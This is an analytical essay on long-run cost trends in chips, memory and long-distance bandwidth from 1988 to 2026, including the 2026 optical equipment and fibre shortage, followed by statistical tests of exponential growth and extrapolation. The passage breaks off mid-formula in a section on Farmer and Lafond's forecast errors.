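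IBS's own later figures are hard to reconcile with a steady rise. In *The Transistor Cliff*, published in Asterisk magazine, Constantin cites IBS for the claim that transistor costs stopped falling in 2011 and have since risen to $2.16 at 3 nm. She gives no unit, but the figure is probably per billion transistors. It cannot be per transistor, since a phone processor would then cost tens of billions of dollars. Zafar, in *Apple A13 & Beyond*, reports 2019 IBS estimates for an Apple chip on 5 nm of $12,500 per wafer, about 530 good chips per wafer and 10.5 billion transistors per chip. That comes to $2.25 per billion transistors.

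If this is the right unit, IBS put the cost of a transistor slightly lower at 3 nm than at 5 nm. Both costs were well below that at 28 nm, where a $2,600 wafer of A7-sized chips works out at $4 per billion transistors even with perfect yield. The unit could instead be 100 million gates, as in Marvell's figures. At four transistors per gate, $2.16 would then mean $5.40 per billion transistors, and Constantin could be right about the rise in cost.

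The evidence for a pause in falling costs just after 28 nm is good, since even a model that agrees with Intel's includes one. The claim that costs never fell again looks wrong for small chips made in very large numbers, but it may well be right for companies with large chips or short production runs.

### Wafer prices for N3 and N2

The cost per transistor fell little, if at all, with TSMC's N3 generation. Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, estimated that an N3E wafer cost about 35% more than an N5 wafer. The densest logic gained 56% in density, which made each transistor about 15% cheaper, in their view the weakest improvement from any major process in over fifty years. A typical chip, which also contains SRAM and analogue circuits, gained only 30% in density, so its transistors got no cheaper.

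For N2, the answer depends on the wafer price, which TSMC does not publish. Estimates for an N3 wafer run from $18,000 to $20,000. IBS puts an N2 wafer at $30,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*. But TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) relays a press report, from shortly before volume production began, that N2 costs only 10–20% more than N3, or $22,000 to $24,000 if an N3 wafer costs $20,000. All of these figures are unofficial, and large customers such as Apple probably pay less. TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026) also notes that TSMC now raises its prices every year.

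The cost of building factories fits the lower estimate better. IBS estimates that a plant producing 50,000 wafers a month costs $28 billion for N2 and $20 billion for N3. Spread over five years of full production, the cost per wafer is $9,300 for N2 and $6,700 for N3. The difference would add about 13% to a $20,000 wafer price. A 50% increase would also require much higher running costs or a larger profit margin.

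The table shows how the cost per transistor changes under each price, assuming N3 costs $20,000, N5 costs $16,000 and yields are equal. It uses TSMC's density gains, which are 15% for a mixed chip and 20% for logic from N3E to N2, and about 50% and 92% from N5 to N2.

| N2 wafer price | Mixed chip, from N3 | Logic, from N3 | Mixed chip, from N5 | Logic, from N5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $22,000 | −4% | −8% | −8% | −28% |
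| $24,000 | +4% | 0% | 0% | −22% |
| $30,000 | +30% | +25% | +25% | −2% |

Even the largest fall, 28% for pure logic over five and a half years, implies a halving time of more than eleven years.

Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, argues that wafer cost per unit of area now rises faster than transistor density. For a mixed chip moving from N3 to N2, he is right if the new wafer costs more than $23,000. Hutcheson, an analyst at TechInsights, had defended Moore's law for over forty years, so his change of mind carries some weight. He thinks manufacturers will keep shrinking transistors because smaller ones make chips more valuable, even if no longer cheaper. In a 2024 forecast on SemiWiki, Scotten Jones, whose models had shown costs falling after 16 nm, also expected logic transistors to become more expensive at 2 nm. He expected modest cost reductions to return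 after a larger shrink at the next node.

In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, Bajarin (2026) finds a steeper rise for large AI chips. In his model, a billion transistors cost about $5.40 on N5 and about $11 on A16, the TSMC process that follows N2. He is more confident that the cost rises than of how much, and gives a range for A16 from the high single digits to the low teens. His N5 figure is more than twice the $2.25 calculated from IBS's inputs for a phone chip on 5 nm, and chip size can explain most of the gap. A wafer has room for about 63 chips the size of Nvidia's H100, each with 80 billion transistors. At $16,000 a wafer, a cost of $5.40 per billion transistors means that 37 of those chips work, a yield of just under 60%.

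### Why memory became more expensive

The sharp rise in memory prices in 2025 and 2026 was mainly due to a shortage. In a shortage, buyers bid up the price of chips that cost no more to make than before, and the price should come down once manufacturers add capacity. A price increase caused by higher manufacturing costs would remain after the new factories opened.

In *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) describe customers who cannot get enough DRAM (a computer's working memory) or NAND (the flash memory that stores its files), and manufacturers who cannot build capacity fast enough. Bajarin reports that buyers have already claimed nearly all the supply into 2028 of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM that sit beside AI processors.

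The decline in manufacturing costs had slowed well before that. Scotten Jones found in 2020 that the cost per bit of DRAM was falling more slowly, and he saw no clear way to speed up the decline. For NAND, which manufacturers make denser by stacking more layers of cells, he warned that the cost per bit might stop falling beyond 400 layers. This slowdown cannot explain a sudden jump in prices, but it meant that falling costs did little to offset one.

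High-bandwidth memory is also more expensive to make than ordinary DRAM, and will still be after the shortage ends, because one failure can ruin a whole stack. If each of twelve layers survives assembly 98% of the time, only 78% of the stacks work.

### Density compared with a price record

Long-distance bandwidth is recorded in prices, so the comparable measure for chips is the price of a transistor. Until 28 nm, density and price gave similar results, because silicon cost about the same per square millimetre and transistors became cheaper roughly as fast as they shrank. Since then, density has risen faster than cost has fallen. Apple's phone chips became about 20 times as dense between the A7 and the A18 Pro, while the cost of a transistor fell by a factor of five or six, by Bajarin's estimates. From N5 to N2, logic density nearly doubled, but the cost of a logic transistor fell by between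 2% and 28%. Writers who compare recent density gains with falling bandwidth prices therefore imply savings on chips that buyers mostly did not receive.

Even the cost of a transistor to the designer differs from the price the final buyer pays. Bajarin puts gross margins on AI processors at around 75%, so they sell for about four times what they cost their sellers.

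## What long-distance bandwidth costs, 1988 to 2026

Chip density kept rising after the cost per transistor had almost stopped falling. Long-distance bandwidth prices had also lagged behind technical progress, but earlier. In the late 1990s the cost of building transatlantic capacity fell by more than a third every year, yet most American customers paid almost the same prices as before.

### What transatlantic cables cost to build

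*Growth in the “New Economy”* (Galbi, 2000) contains the best early record of builders' costs. Douglas Galbi, an economist at the Federal Communications Commission (the US telecoms regulator), divided the cost of each transatlantic fibre cable by its capacity in gigabits per second (Gbps).

| Cable | Year | Cost per Gbps ($ million) | Capacity (Gbps) | Total cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
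| TAT-8 | 1988 | 744 | 0.5 | 360 |
| PTAT-1 | 1989 | 367 | 1.1 | 400 |
| TAT-9 | 1992 | 420 | 1.0 | 406 |
| TAT-10 | 1992 | 207 | 1.5 | 300 |
| TAT-11 | 1993 | 193 | 1.5 | 280 |
| TAT-12/13 | 1995 | 32.6 | 23.2 | 756 |
| Gemini | 1997 | 22.4 | 23.2 | 520 |
| Atlantic Crossing (AC-1) | 1998 | 13.7 | 61.9 | 850 |
| TAT-14 | 2000 | 3.0 | 495.5 | 1,500 |
| Level 3 | 2001 | 2.4 | 247.7 | 600 |
| Hibernia | 2001 | 5.1 | 123.9 | 630 |

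TAT-8, the first fibre cable across the Atlantic, cost $744 million per Gbps. Twelve years later, TAT-14 cost $3 million per Gbps, a 248-fold fall. The cost per Gbps therefore fell by an average of 37% a year, halving every 18 months. TAT-14 cost four times as much as TAT-8 in total, but it could carry about 1,000 times as much data.

Most of the gain came from two inventions, the optical amplifier and the use of many wavelengths on one fibre. Light fades as it travels through glass, so a long cable needs a device every few tens of kilometres to restore the signal. In TAT-8 these devices converted the light into an electrical signal, cleaned it up and used it to drive a new laser. Their electronics worked at one speed and on one wavelength, which fixed the cable's capacity when it was laid. An optical amplifier is a length of fibre containing erbium. A pump laser supplies energy to the erbium,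 which passes it on to the signal, so the signal gets stronger without being converted to electricity.

This kind of amplifier strengthens many wavelengths at once, so engineers could send several channels down the same fibre and later add more by changing only the equipment on shore. TAT-12/13 was the first transatlantic system with optical amplifiers, and TAT-14 had 16 wavelengths on each fibre.

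Like the inventions, the savings came in steps. The cost per Gbps fell 24% a year from TAT-8 to TAT-11, 83% in the two years to TAT-12/13, and then 38% a year to TAT-14. If the series ended with Hibernia instead of TAT-14, the average fall would be 32% a year. Galbi quotes the head of optical networking at Lucent, who said that the performance of optical equipment per dollar had improved 100-fold in ten years. This separate estimate implies a 37% annual fall in cost, the same as the average to TAT-14, though Lucent sold such equipment and so had an interest in reporting large improvements.

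Each of these figures is the cost of building a cable divided by its full capacity. If the owner sells only a tenth of that capacity, the construction cost per Gbps sold is ten times higher.

### What American customers paid in the 1990s

Galbi found that most buyers had not received the savings. His most complete data are for local circuits, the leased lines of 10 to 15 miles that connect one telephone company office to another. He calculated an average monthly price per megabit per second (Mbps) from the rates and sales of two regional companies, Bell Atlantic (south) and US West. It fell from $161 in 1990 to $69 in 1994, or 19% a year, but only from $66 in 1995 to $56 in 2000, or 3% a year.

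Averages like these can fall just because customers move to larger circuits, which cost less per Mbps. In 2000, a 1.5 Mbps circuit cost $112 per Mbps and a 45 Mbps circuit cost $17. The 45 Mbps circuit cost 6% more than it had in 1990. Contracts for these circuits had become shorter, and shorter contracts have higher rates, but after adjusting for this, Galbi still found that prices fell only 10–15% over the five years to 2000.

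Local circuits are weak evidence about long-distance prices, and Galbi had much less data on long-distance lines because US carriers did not have to justify those rates to the regulator and often negotiated them privately. The research firm Dataquest put the average price of a 45 Mbps long-distance line at $5,830 a month in 1995 and $4,750 in 1999, a fall of 5% a year. MCI, a large carrier, charged 42% more for a 1,000-mile line of that capacity in December 1997 than in June 1996. Favoured customers could get discounts of 50% or more, so list prices overstate what they paid. But discounts would have had to grow every year for the prices they paid to fall as cable costs did.

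Galbi attributes the gap to how the market worked. Once a company has built a network, carrying more data on it costs very little, so a price war could push prices far below what the company needs to recover its investment. This gives companies good reason to avoid competing on price. Companies also sold lines between particular pairs of places, and for most of the huge number of pairs, a customer had few sellers to choose from. In his view, more competitors of the same kind would not change much, and buyers and sellers needed common meeting points where they could trade a standard product.

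British prices support his view. BT, the former monopoly, charged about 40% more for a 300 km, 2 Mbps line than its counterparts in France and Germany, even though Britain had had rival networks for over a decade and those countries had opened their markets only in 1998.

Prices also fell on the few exchanges that traded standard circuits. On Ratexchange, the price of 45 Mbps circuits on the main east-west routes in the United States fell 39% between June 1998 and September 1999. The world index of Band-X, which was stronger in Europe, fell 63% between October 1998 and July 2000. Those are annual falls of 33% and 43%, about as fast as the cost of building cables fell.

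This does not prove that the exchanges caused the lower prices. Band-X prices fell most on the busiest routes, where companies were also laying the most new fibre. Exchanges also handled only a small share of sales, and Galbi warns against treating their prices as typical. But the contrast rules out a simple link between technology and price, because sellers on the exchanges and sellers of ordinary leased lines could buy the same optical equipment, and only the exchange prices fell quickly. Galbi concluded in July 2000 that the bandwidth revolution many people had predicted in the mid-1990s had not yet happened.

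### The glut and the crash

By Galbi's figures, the combined capacity of US cables across the Atlantic and Pacific rose twelvefold, from 71 Gbps in 1998 to 868 Gbps in 2000. Traffic on the main internet routes was doubling about once a year by then, so it would have grown only about fourfold over the same two years.

Many builders believed traffic was growing much faster. In 1998 the US Department of Commerce repeated an estimate from UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers, that traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it by more than 12 each year. Part of the error came from how UUNET measured growth. According to a source inside the company, it multiplied bandwidth by distance, so extending a 100-mile network to 1,000 miles at the same speed counted as tenfold growth.

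Builders had borrowed to pay for much of the new fibre, and the revenue they expected did not come. Global Crossing, which had built AC-1, went bankrupt in January 2002, and UUNET's owner WorldCom followed in July. The fibre stayed in place, and a buyer who gets a cable from a bankrupt owner for a fraction of its original cost can profit at prices that would have ruined the builder. Any owner with idle capacity also gains by selling it for more than the small cost of running it. With so many owners holding unsold capacity, the restraint that Galbi described in the 1990s broke down.

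Bandwidth prices thus fell after 2000 for two reasons. Equipment kept improving, which can go on lowering prices for as long as engineers find improvements. The bankruptcies also wiped out part of the original investment, which can happen only once for each cable.

### IP transit prices since 1998

IP transit has a longer price record than leased lines. William Norton, a co-founder of the data-centre company Equinix, collected prices from network operators and published them on his site DrPeering. His series starts at about $1,200 per Mbps per month in 1998 and reaches about $5 in 2010. That is a 240-fold fall in twelve years, or 37% a year, the same rate as for transatlantic cable costs in the twelve years to 2000. The annual fall ranged from 16% to about 50%. Norton gathered the prices informally, so the figure for any single year is weak evidence, but no plausible error would change the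 conclusion that prices fell by a factor of hundreds.

The decline has since slowed. *IP Transit Pricing in 2026* (Boudreau 2026) gives current prices from TeleGeography, a research firm that collects them from carriers. Most customers now connect through ports of 100 gigabits per second (100 GigE), and a growing number buy 400 GigE. In the main American and European cities, the median price for 400 GigE in the second quarter of 2026 was $0.08 per Mbps per month. A 400 GigE port cost on average 3.5 times as much as a 100 GigE port, so 100 GigE cost about $0.09 per Mbps. The price has fallen about 22% a year from Norton's $5 in 2010, though the comparison is rough because ports were much smaller then.

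The median price of 100 GigE across TeleGeography's selected cities fell 17% a year from 2023 to 2026. Prices fell 11–13% a year in London, New York and Singapore, while declines elsewhere ranged from 11% a year in São Paulo to 35% in Mumbai. By 2026, the price was about 70% of its 2023 level in São Paulo and 27% in Mumbai.

The reasons for the fall also differ by place. Boudreau credits the fall in the large hubs mainly to new transmission technology. In Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, new submarine cables with more fibre pairs have brought in new competitors. Networks there also exchange more traffic locally, and companies such as Google and Netflix keep copies of popular content nearby, so a smaller part of the transit price pays for crossing an ocean. Mumbai's 35% fall therefore comes partly from customers needing less long-distance capacity and partly from the end of local monopolies.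 Competition in the hubs has been strong for decades, so their 11–13% fall is probably the better guide to how much technology alone now lowers the price.

It is less clear whether the pace has picked up recently. TeleGeography reported that prices fell 13% a year from 2021 to 2024 (Boudreau, Hjembo and Mauldin, slides in *TeleGeography Workshop*, 2025) and 12% a year from 2022 to 2025 (*The State of the Network*, 2026). A jump to 17% would mean that prices fell much faster between 2025 and 2026 than between 2022 and 2023. That could have happened, but TeleGeography may also have changed which cities it includes.

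The lowest prices on offer are also uncertain. *The State of the Network* reports that the cheapest 100 GigE offers held steady at $0.05 per Mbps in 2025, while Boudreau's 2026 article reports that they held steady at $0.03 in 2026. Both can be right only if the price fell 40% in between, which would mean it was not steady. The lowest 10 GigE offer was $0.07 in both years. In both reports, TeleGeography says that the cheapest carriers in the hubs have stopped cutting their prices and the others are lowering theirs to match. If so, part of the fall in the median price comes from this convergence and will end when most carriers charge the lowest price.

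Buyers can still save by moving to larger ports. In 2025 a 100 GigE port cost 6.6 times as much as a 10 GigE port, so a customer who used its full capacity paid 34% less per Mbps. A price series for one port size leaves out this saving. Similarly, the average price of Galbi's circuits fell while the 45 Mbps circuit got no cheaper.

### Wavelength prices by route

Wavelength prices track the cost of long-distance transmission more closely than transit prices do. TeleGeography's average price for a 100 Gbps wavelength fell 18% a year from 2017 to 2020 and 13% a year from 2020 to 2023, according to *Bandwidth Price Erosion* (Boudreau, 2024). *Customers Are Consuming More Bandwidth Than Ever* (Boudreau, 2025) reports a fall of 11% a year from 2021 to 2024. A price falling 18% a year halves in three and a half years, and one falling 11% a year halves in six.

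The table shows the annual fall in price on individual routes. The 2022–2025 figure is from Wood (2026), in *Latin America Bandwidth Market Review*. TeleGeography has not published figures for every route in every period, and its averages may cover slightly different sets of routes.

| Route | 2017–2020 | 2020–2023 | 2021–2024 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of key routes | 18% | 13% | 11% | – |
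| Miami–São Paulo | 22% | 28% | 25% | 21% |
| Johannesburg–London | – | 22% | 15% | – |
| Hong Kong–Singapore | 16% | 6% | – | – |
| Singapore–Tokyo | – | – | 6% | – |
| Marseille–Singapore | 28% | 2% | 2% | – |

The annual price decline on the Marseille–Singapore route slowed from 28% to 2%. Optical technology kept improving after 2020, and carriers on that route could buy the same equipment as carriers between Miami and São Paulo, so the difference came from new cables. Attacks on shipping and rival claims to Yemeni waters delayed cables through the Red Sea, including 2Africa, which is mostly laid but whose owners cannot finish the stretch off Yemen. In the South China Sea, builders struggled to get Chinese permits, and the SJC-2 cable, due in late 2020, opened in July 2025. In southern Africa, the new Equiano cable added a lot of capacity, and the price from Johannesburg to London dropped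 quickly.

The most recent data come from Latin America, where carriers were adding cables. Wood finds that 100 Gbps prices fell 20% a year from 2022 to 2025 on all the routes TeleGeography tracks between that region and the United States. Among the main routes, prices fell fastest on Buenos Aires–Miami, at 30% a year. TeleGeography expects delayed cables to make prices fall faster in Asia too, and it forecasts further declines on the key routes until 2032.

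Prices differ between routes as much as their rates of decline do. At the end of 2024, a 100 Gbps wavelength cost $12,000 a month between Miami and São Paulo and $32,272 between Johannesburg and London. The Johannesburg–London price was 5.9 times the London–New York price, which implies that London–New York cost about $5,500. Three years earlier the ratio was 7.5. Since Johannesburg–London was falling 15% a year, London–New York must have been falling about 8% a year. The cheapest and most competitive ocean route in this group had one of the slower declines, which again suggests that many of the fastest declines elsewhere are prices catching up with those on more competitive routes.

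Prices vary even on a single route. At the end of 2025, carriers quoted between about $5,000 and $20,000 a month for 100 Gbps from Miami to São Paulo. Over the previous three years, the lowest price fell 30% a year and the median 21%.

The London–New York price works out at about $0.055 per Mbps per month, compared with $106 for Dataquest's 1999 average for a 45 Mbps line in the United States. That is a nearly 2,000-fold fall in 25 years, or 26% a year, though the comparison is rough because it sets a small domestic circuit against a large transatlantic one. Recent declines have been much slower than 26% a year, so prices must have fallen faster earlier in the period, as transit prices did.

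It also gives a rough minimum for how far builders' costs have fallen since Galbi's table ends. A submarine cable lasts about 25 years. At $5,500 a month for 100 Gbps, an owner who sold all the capacity for 25 years would take in about $16,500 per Gbps. The Level 3 cable of 2001 cost $2.4 million per Gbps, so unless owners are now building at a loss, the cost per Gbps has fallen at least 145-fold, or about 20% a year. The actual drop is probably larger, since owners also pay for repairs and staff and rarely sell all their capacity.

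Larger circuits have so far brought little saving on ocean routes. Schult (2026) reports in *400G* that a 400 Gbps wavelength between London and New York cost 3.8 times as much as a 100 Gbps one at the end of 2025, or only 5% less per Gbps. Between Frankfurt and London, where carriers compete on overland routes, it cost 2.6 times as much, or 35% less per Gbps.

Most of the data on these routes never has a market price. By 2024, content and cloud companies, chiefly Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, accounted for almost three quarters of international bandwidth demand, and for at least 80% across the Atlantic and the Pacific. They increasingly build their own cables or buy whole fibre pairs, so they care about unit cost. TeleGeography's prices are what everyone else pays. The large companies still affect those prices, because they have often sold spare fibre pairs to carriers, which then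 compete for smaller customers. Schult reports concern in the industry that the large companies may sell fewer pairs in future, which would slow the fall in prices even if building costs kept falling.

### The shortage of 2026

While service prices were falling, the equipment and fibre needed to provide the service became scarce. RETN, an international network operator, reported in a white paper of 9 November 2026 that optical networking equipment cost about 50% more than at the start of the year (EconoTimes, *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%*, 2026). Orders that once took about three months now take 12 to 15 months, and some take 18 or longer. RETN blames AI data centres, which compete for the same chips and components.

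The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI热潮推高光网络设备价格，有运营商等交付最久得等一年半* (2026) reports that RETN also blames scarce raw materials, too few skilled workers and transport problems, and that some operators had postponed upgrades to save money and must now buy at the worst time.

The 50% price increase that RETN faced probably did not apply to every buyer. The research firm Dell'Oro found that optical transport sales grew 24% in the third quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro*. If all buyers had paid 50% more, manufacturers would have shipped about 17% less equipment, which is hard to believe during a building boom. More likely, the largest cloud companies were still paying prices they had agreed earlier, while smaller operators such as RETN faced the full increase on new orders. Supply was already strained in 2025. Ciena, a leading manufacturer, had about $5 billion of unfilled orders at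 the end of that year, and its finance chief described the company as "essentially sold out", according to Fierce Network's *Ciena’s optical orders soar* (2025).

Fibre prices have risen much more. *AI引爆光纖荒！供應吃緊至2028年 電信商長約搶貨* (蘇, 2026) cites figures released in October by the research firm TrendForce, which estimates demand in 2026 at 577 million fibre-kilometres (one kilometre of a single fibre) and the shortfall at 180 million, nearly a third of demand. Factories were running at 92% of capacity, and stocks had fallen from four months' supply in 2024 to one month.

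TrendForce compares average spot prices in 2026 with those in 2025:

| Type of fibre | Price in 2026 compared with 2025 |
|---|---|
| For main routes and links between data centres | about 2.8 times |
| Standard telecom fibre | about 3.7 times |
| Bend-resistant fibre for wiring inside data centres | more than 5 times |

The Chinese wording could also mean that prices rose *by* these multiples, which would make the first figure 3.8 times. RETN's white paper supports the lower reading, giving a range of 2.8 to more than five times the 2025 level. But this range matches TrendForce's so closely that RETN probably took it from there, so it does not confirm the size of the increase. *Optical fibre prices rise as preform availability tightens* (Ali, 2026), from the consultancy CRU, provides separate confirmation of a steep rise. It reports that the price of bare fibre in China rose more than 80%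 between November 2025 and January 2026, and exceeded the European price for the first time in over seven years.

Standard telecom fibre became scarce partly because manufacturers moved production to the more profitable bend-resistant type, which data centres and drones use, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers are consuming fiber optic cable*. Adding capacity for preforms, the thick glass rods that makers draw into fibre, takes 18 to 24 months. TrendForce expects supply to stay tight until at least 2028. Large buyers are securing supplies well ahead, and in September 2026 the American carrier Verizon agreed to buy 129 million fibre-kilometres from Corning between 2027 and 2032.

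### How services get cheaper while their inputs get dearer

The price of bandwidth depends first on the capacity already in place. An owner with spare wavelengths on a working cable needs no new fibre to serve another customer, and may already have the equipment. Competition between such owners keeps pushing prices down, regardless of what a new cable would cost. A rise in input prices affects customers only when owners run out of spare capacity and will not add more unless they can charge more.

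How soon owners fill their existing capacity depends on how much of it is idle. International bandwidth demand grew 29% in 2024. If demand on a route grows at that rate, owners using half of their capacity will fill the rest in ln 2 / ln 1.29 = 2.7 years, and owners using three quarters will fill it in 1.1 years. With supply tight until 2028, existing capacity could last through the shortage on some routes but not on others.

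Input costs are also only part of what a service costs. On a new land route, builders spend far more on digging and on permission to dig than on fibre, so even a tripling of the fibre price adds modestly to the total. Equipment matters more. If it makes up 40% of the cost of adding capacity, a 50% rise in its price raises that cost by 20%. Where prices normally fall 11% a year, that cancels about a year and a half of decline. A 50% rise in the whole cost of a service would cancel about three and a half years. In either case, prices stay higher than they would have been, but they can keep falling at the old rate if engineers keep getting more data out of each piece of equipment.

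In the last shortage, equipment makers ran short of the circuit cards that send and receive the light. TeleGeography's *Wavelength Pricing Intel From The Conference Circuit* (Boudreau, 2024) reports that this delayed new capacity and held prices steady in 2023. Customers began to ask whether prices were going up. Over the three years from 2020, though, the average price still fell 13% a year, compared with 18% before, and prices nearly stopped falling only on routes that were also waiting for new cables. The cards were available again by mid-2024. The present shortage includes fibre as well as equipment and may last longer, so its effect on prices could be larger.

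Published service prices are too old to reflect the rise in equipment prices that RETN describes. TeleGeography's latest wavelength prices are from the end of 2025, before the rise. Its latest transit prices are from the second quarter of 2026, but equipment that operators ordered in the first half of that year will mostly arrive in 2027. RETN, which sells capacity, also has an interest in persuading customers to order early. Even if the price per Mbps keeps falling, some customers will pay more in total because they want more separate routes in case one fails. RETN says these customers used to ask for two lines to a distant site and now want at least four. It also says a line on a physically separate path can cost €1,800 a month when an ordinary one costs €600.

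## Statistical tests of exponential growth and of extrapolation

The price of IP transit fell about 37% a year until 2010 and 17% a year more recently. On a logarithmic scale, either period alone could look like a straight line, but the two lines have different slopes. Researchers have therefore used much longer records to test whether technologies improve at constant rates. They have also tested whether assuming a constant rate gives good forecasts across dozens of technologies.

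### A century of storage, transport and computing

In 2006 Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published a database that divides information technology into three tasks: storing information, transporting it and computing with it. Each task has one measure of performance and one of performance per dollar. For transport, performance is the speed of the best cable in kilobits per second, and performance per dollar is that speed divided by the cable's length and its cost in 2004 dollars. The measures don't depend on how a device works, so a punch card and an optical disc can appear in the same series. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century.

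Koh and Magee fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each measure. In *The Progress in Wireless Data Transport and its Role in the Evolving Internet*, Amaya and Magee (2008) report that Koh and Magee found growth of 19–37% a year and no lasting sign of a limit. But a straight-line fit assumes a constant growth rate, and a slightly curved series can still lie close to a line.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested for a bend in the same six series. They used only the observations that set a new record and fitted a curve that includes the exponential as a special case:

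y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, and α and β set the level and the pace. The shape parameter λ determines how the curve bends, which is easiest to see from the doubling time at any moment:

doubling time = ln 2 × (1 + λ(α + βt)) / β

The doubling time changes by λ ln 2 years each year. If λ is zero, the doubling time is constant and growth is exponential. If λ is −0.1, the doubling time shortens by 0.07 years each year, so a technology that doubles every ten years at first will double every three years a century later.

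They also allowed for errors that persist. One good invention can keep a series above its trend for years, and a test that treated those years as independent evidence would reject a constant rate of progress too often. Even with this allowance, λ was significantly below zero in all six series, which means that progress had accelerated in each of them.

Nagy and colleagues could not establish what form the acceleration took. They compared their curve with two exponentials joined at a break and with Kurzweil's double exponential, whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. On a measure similar to the one Burg and Ausubel used, the broken exponential scored better than their own curve in five of the six series, but the differences were too small to decide between them. The three curves nearly coincide over the years with data and diverge widely afterwards, so how well any of them fits is of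 little help in forecasting the next few decades.

They also doubted that the acceleration could last. With λ below zero, the doubling time eventually reaches zero and performance becomes infinite. This is impossible, so growth would have to depart from the curve before then. Their estimates of when this would happen were too uncertain to use. They wrote that physical limits might intervene, and that money might run out sooner because the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years.

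The data end in the early 2000s, just after the telecoms boom. The cost of transatlantic capacity had been halving every 18 months, but wavelength prices now take about six years to halve. The doubling time of logic density has also lengthened, from about two years in the 1990s to about six. Neither wavelength prices nor logic density is among the six measures, but improvement in both has slowed sharply, whereas continued acceleration would have required shorter doubling times.

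Computing per dollar is one of the six, and Kurzweil's own figures offer a check. In 2001 he put its doubling time at about a year. He later reported an 11,200-fold gain since 2005, which is 13.5 doublings. If the gain runs to 2024, when he published the figure, computing per dollar doubled every 17 months. That is still very fast, but it is slower than the 2001 rate, and a double exponential requires the rate to increase.

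The recent data therefore add to the evidence against a constant rate, but they also make acceleration less plausible. A long rise that speeds up and then slows down looks more like the successive S-curves that Burg and Ausubel fitted to chip density.

### Few jumps, but one long pause

Growth can also depart from an exponential by jumping. The research group AI Impacts looks for technologies that suddenly made progress that would have taken more than ten years at their earlier rate. Its *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) covers three series. Two track the speed of a link multiplied by the distance it can cover, one for all technologies from 1840 to 2015 and the other for optical fibre alone from 1975 to 2000. Engineers use this product because pulses of light spread out as they travel, so a faster signal has a shorter range. The third series tracks transatlantic capacity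 from 1956 to 2018.

AI Impacts found no jump worth more than ten years of progress in any of these series, but for the longest one this depends on the assumed trend. Against an exponential trend, the arrival of optical fibre was a jump of 27 years. The jump disappears only if the logarithm of performance was growing exponentially, which AI Impacts considers the better fit. The series also leaves out small improvements. After accounting for the best coaxial cables and the first, poorer fibres, AI Impacts estimates that fibre at most doubled performance, which is about six years of progress.

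Transatlantic capacity grew unusually fast from 1996 to 2001 and then stagnated for 15 years, which AI Impacts tentatively attributes to overinvestment during the dot-com boom. IP transit prices kept falling through most of this period of stagnation, so predicting prices from capacity would have given badly wrong results.

The individual figures deserve little weight. AI Impacts read two of the series off published charts and took the third mostly from Wikipedia. Its page has also carried a notice of uncorrected errors since January 2023, though AI Impacts thinks they probably don't affect the overall conclusion.

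### Tuomi and Kurzweil on chips

Tuomi argues that chips never followed a steady exponential, and he tests the popular versions of Moore's law against Intel's data. He uses a count of 2,250 transistors for Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971. If the number had doubled every 18 months, the Pentium 4 of 2000 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than its actual 42 million. Doubling every two years gives a much better estimate, about 10 million too high.

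The pace also varied a lot within those three decades. Tuomi calculates a doubling time of 22 months for the first ten years of microprocessors, about 33 months after the 386 and 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Transistor counts then rose sharply because Intel moved fast memory onto the processor. One Celeron processor had 7.5 million transistors in June 1998, and a version released a couple of months later had 19 million.

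Some of this unevenness comes from Tuomi's method. He plots every Intel processor, and Intel sold 18 variants of the Pentium II alone. Later variants with the same number of transistors flatten the trend, so the 54-month figure probably exaggerates the slowdown at the leading edge. But Burg and Ausubel kept only each year's densest chip and still found an uneven pace.

Tuomi also points out that anyone who draws such a chart must choose a date for each chip. The 16-kilobit memory chip belongs in 1976 if chips are dated by when they became available, but in 1983 if they are dated by when shipments peaked. Most charts of Moore's law do not specify which rule they use, and being able to move each point by a few years makes it easy to produce a straight line.

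Chip prices also fell at uneven rates. An index of memory chip prices fell 41% a year in the late 1970s and 19% a year from 1986 to 1996. Microprocessor prices, adjusted for quality, fell 12% in 1988 and 66% in 1995. Tuomi thinks the industry could improve its chips so quickly because, for decades, it could sell almost anything it made. He expected demand to matter more as the industry matured, which would make the old trends a worse guide to the future.

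Kurzweil can reply that his law concerns computing per dollar, not transistor counts, and allows for a rising rate. Some of Tuomi's evidence supports him. After adjustment for quality, desktop computer prices fell 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, then 34% a year until 1994 and 41% a year until 1999. But these figures depend on how economists value improvements in quality, and another method gives a fall of only 17% a year for 1995–2000.

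Tuomi is right that no fixed doubling time describes the record, and assuming 18 months produces enormous errors. His stronger claim, that Moore's law "never was valid", goes too far for the two-year version, whose prediction was within about a quarter of the actual value after 29 years. A forecaster could have done well with that version, but would have needed to know how large an error to expect.

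### Measuring how wrong an extrapolation will be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They start from the generalised Moore's law and treat a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + noise

The drift μ is the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost, and it is negative when costs fall. The noise is a random shock whose typical size is K. A forecaster using a random walk starts from today's cost because shocks are permanent, whereas one using an ordinary trend line expects the cost to return to the line after a bad year. Because the yearly changes sum to the total change over the period, the estimated drift depends only on the first and last observations.

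If the shocks in different years are unrelated, the variance of the forecast error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

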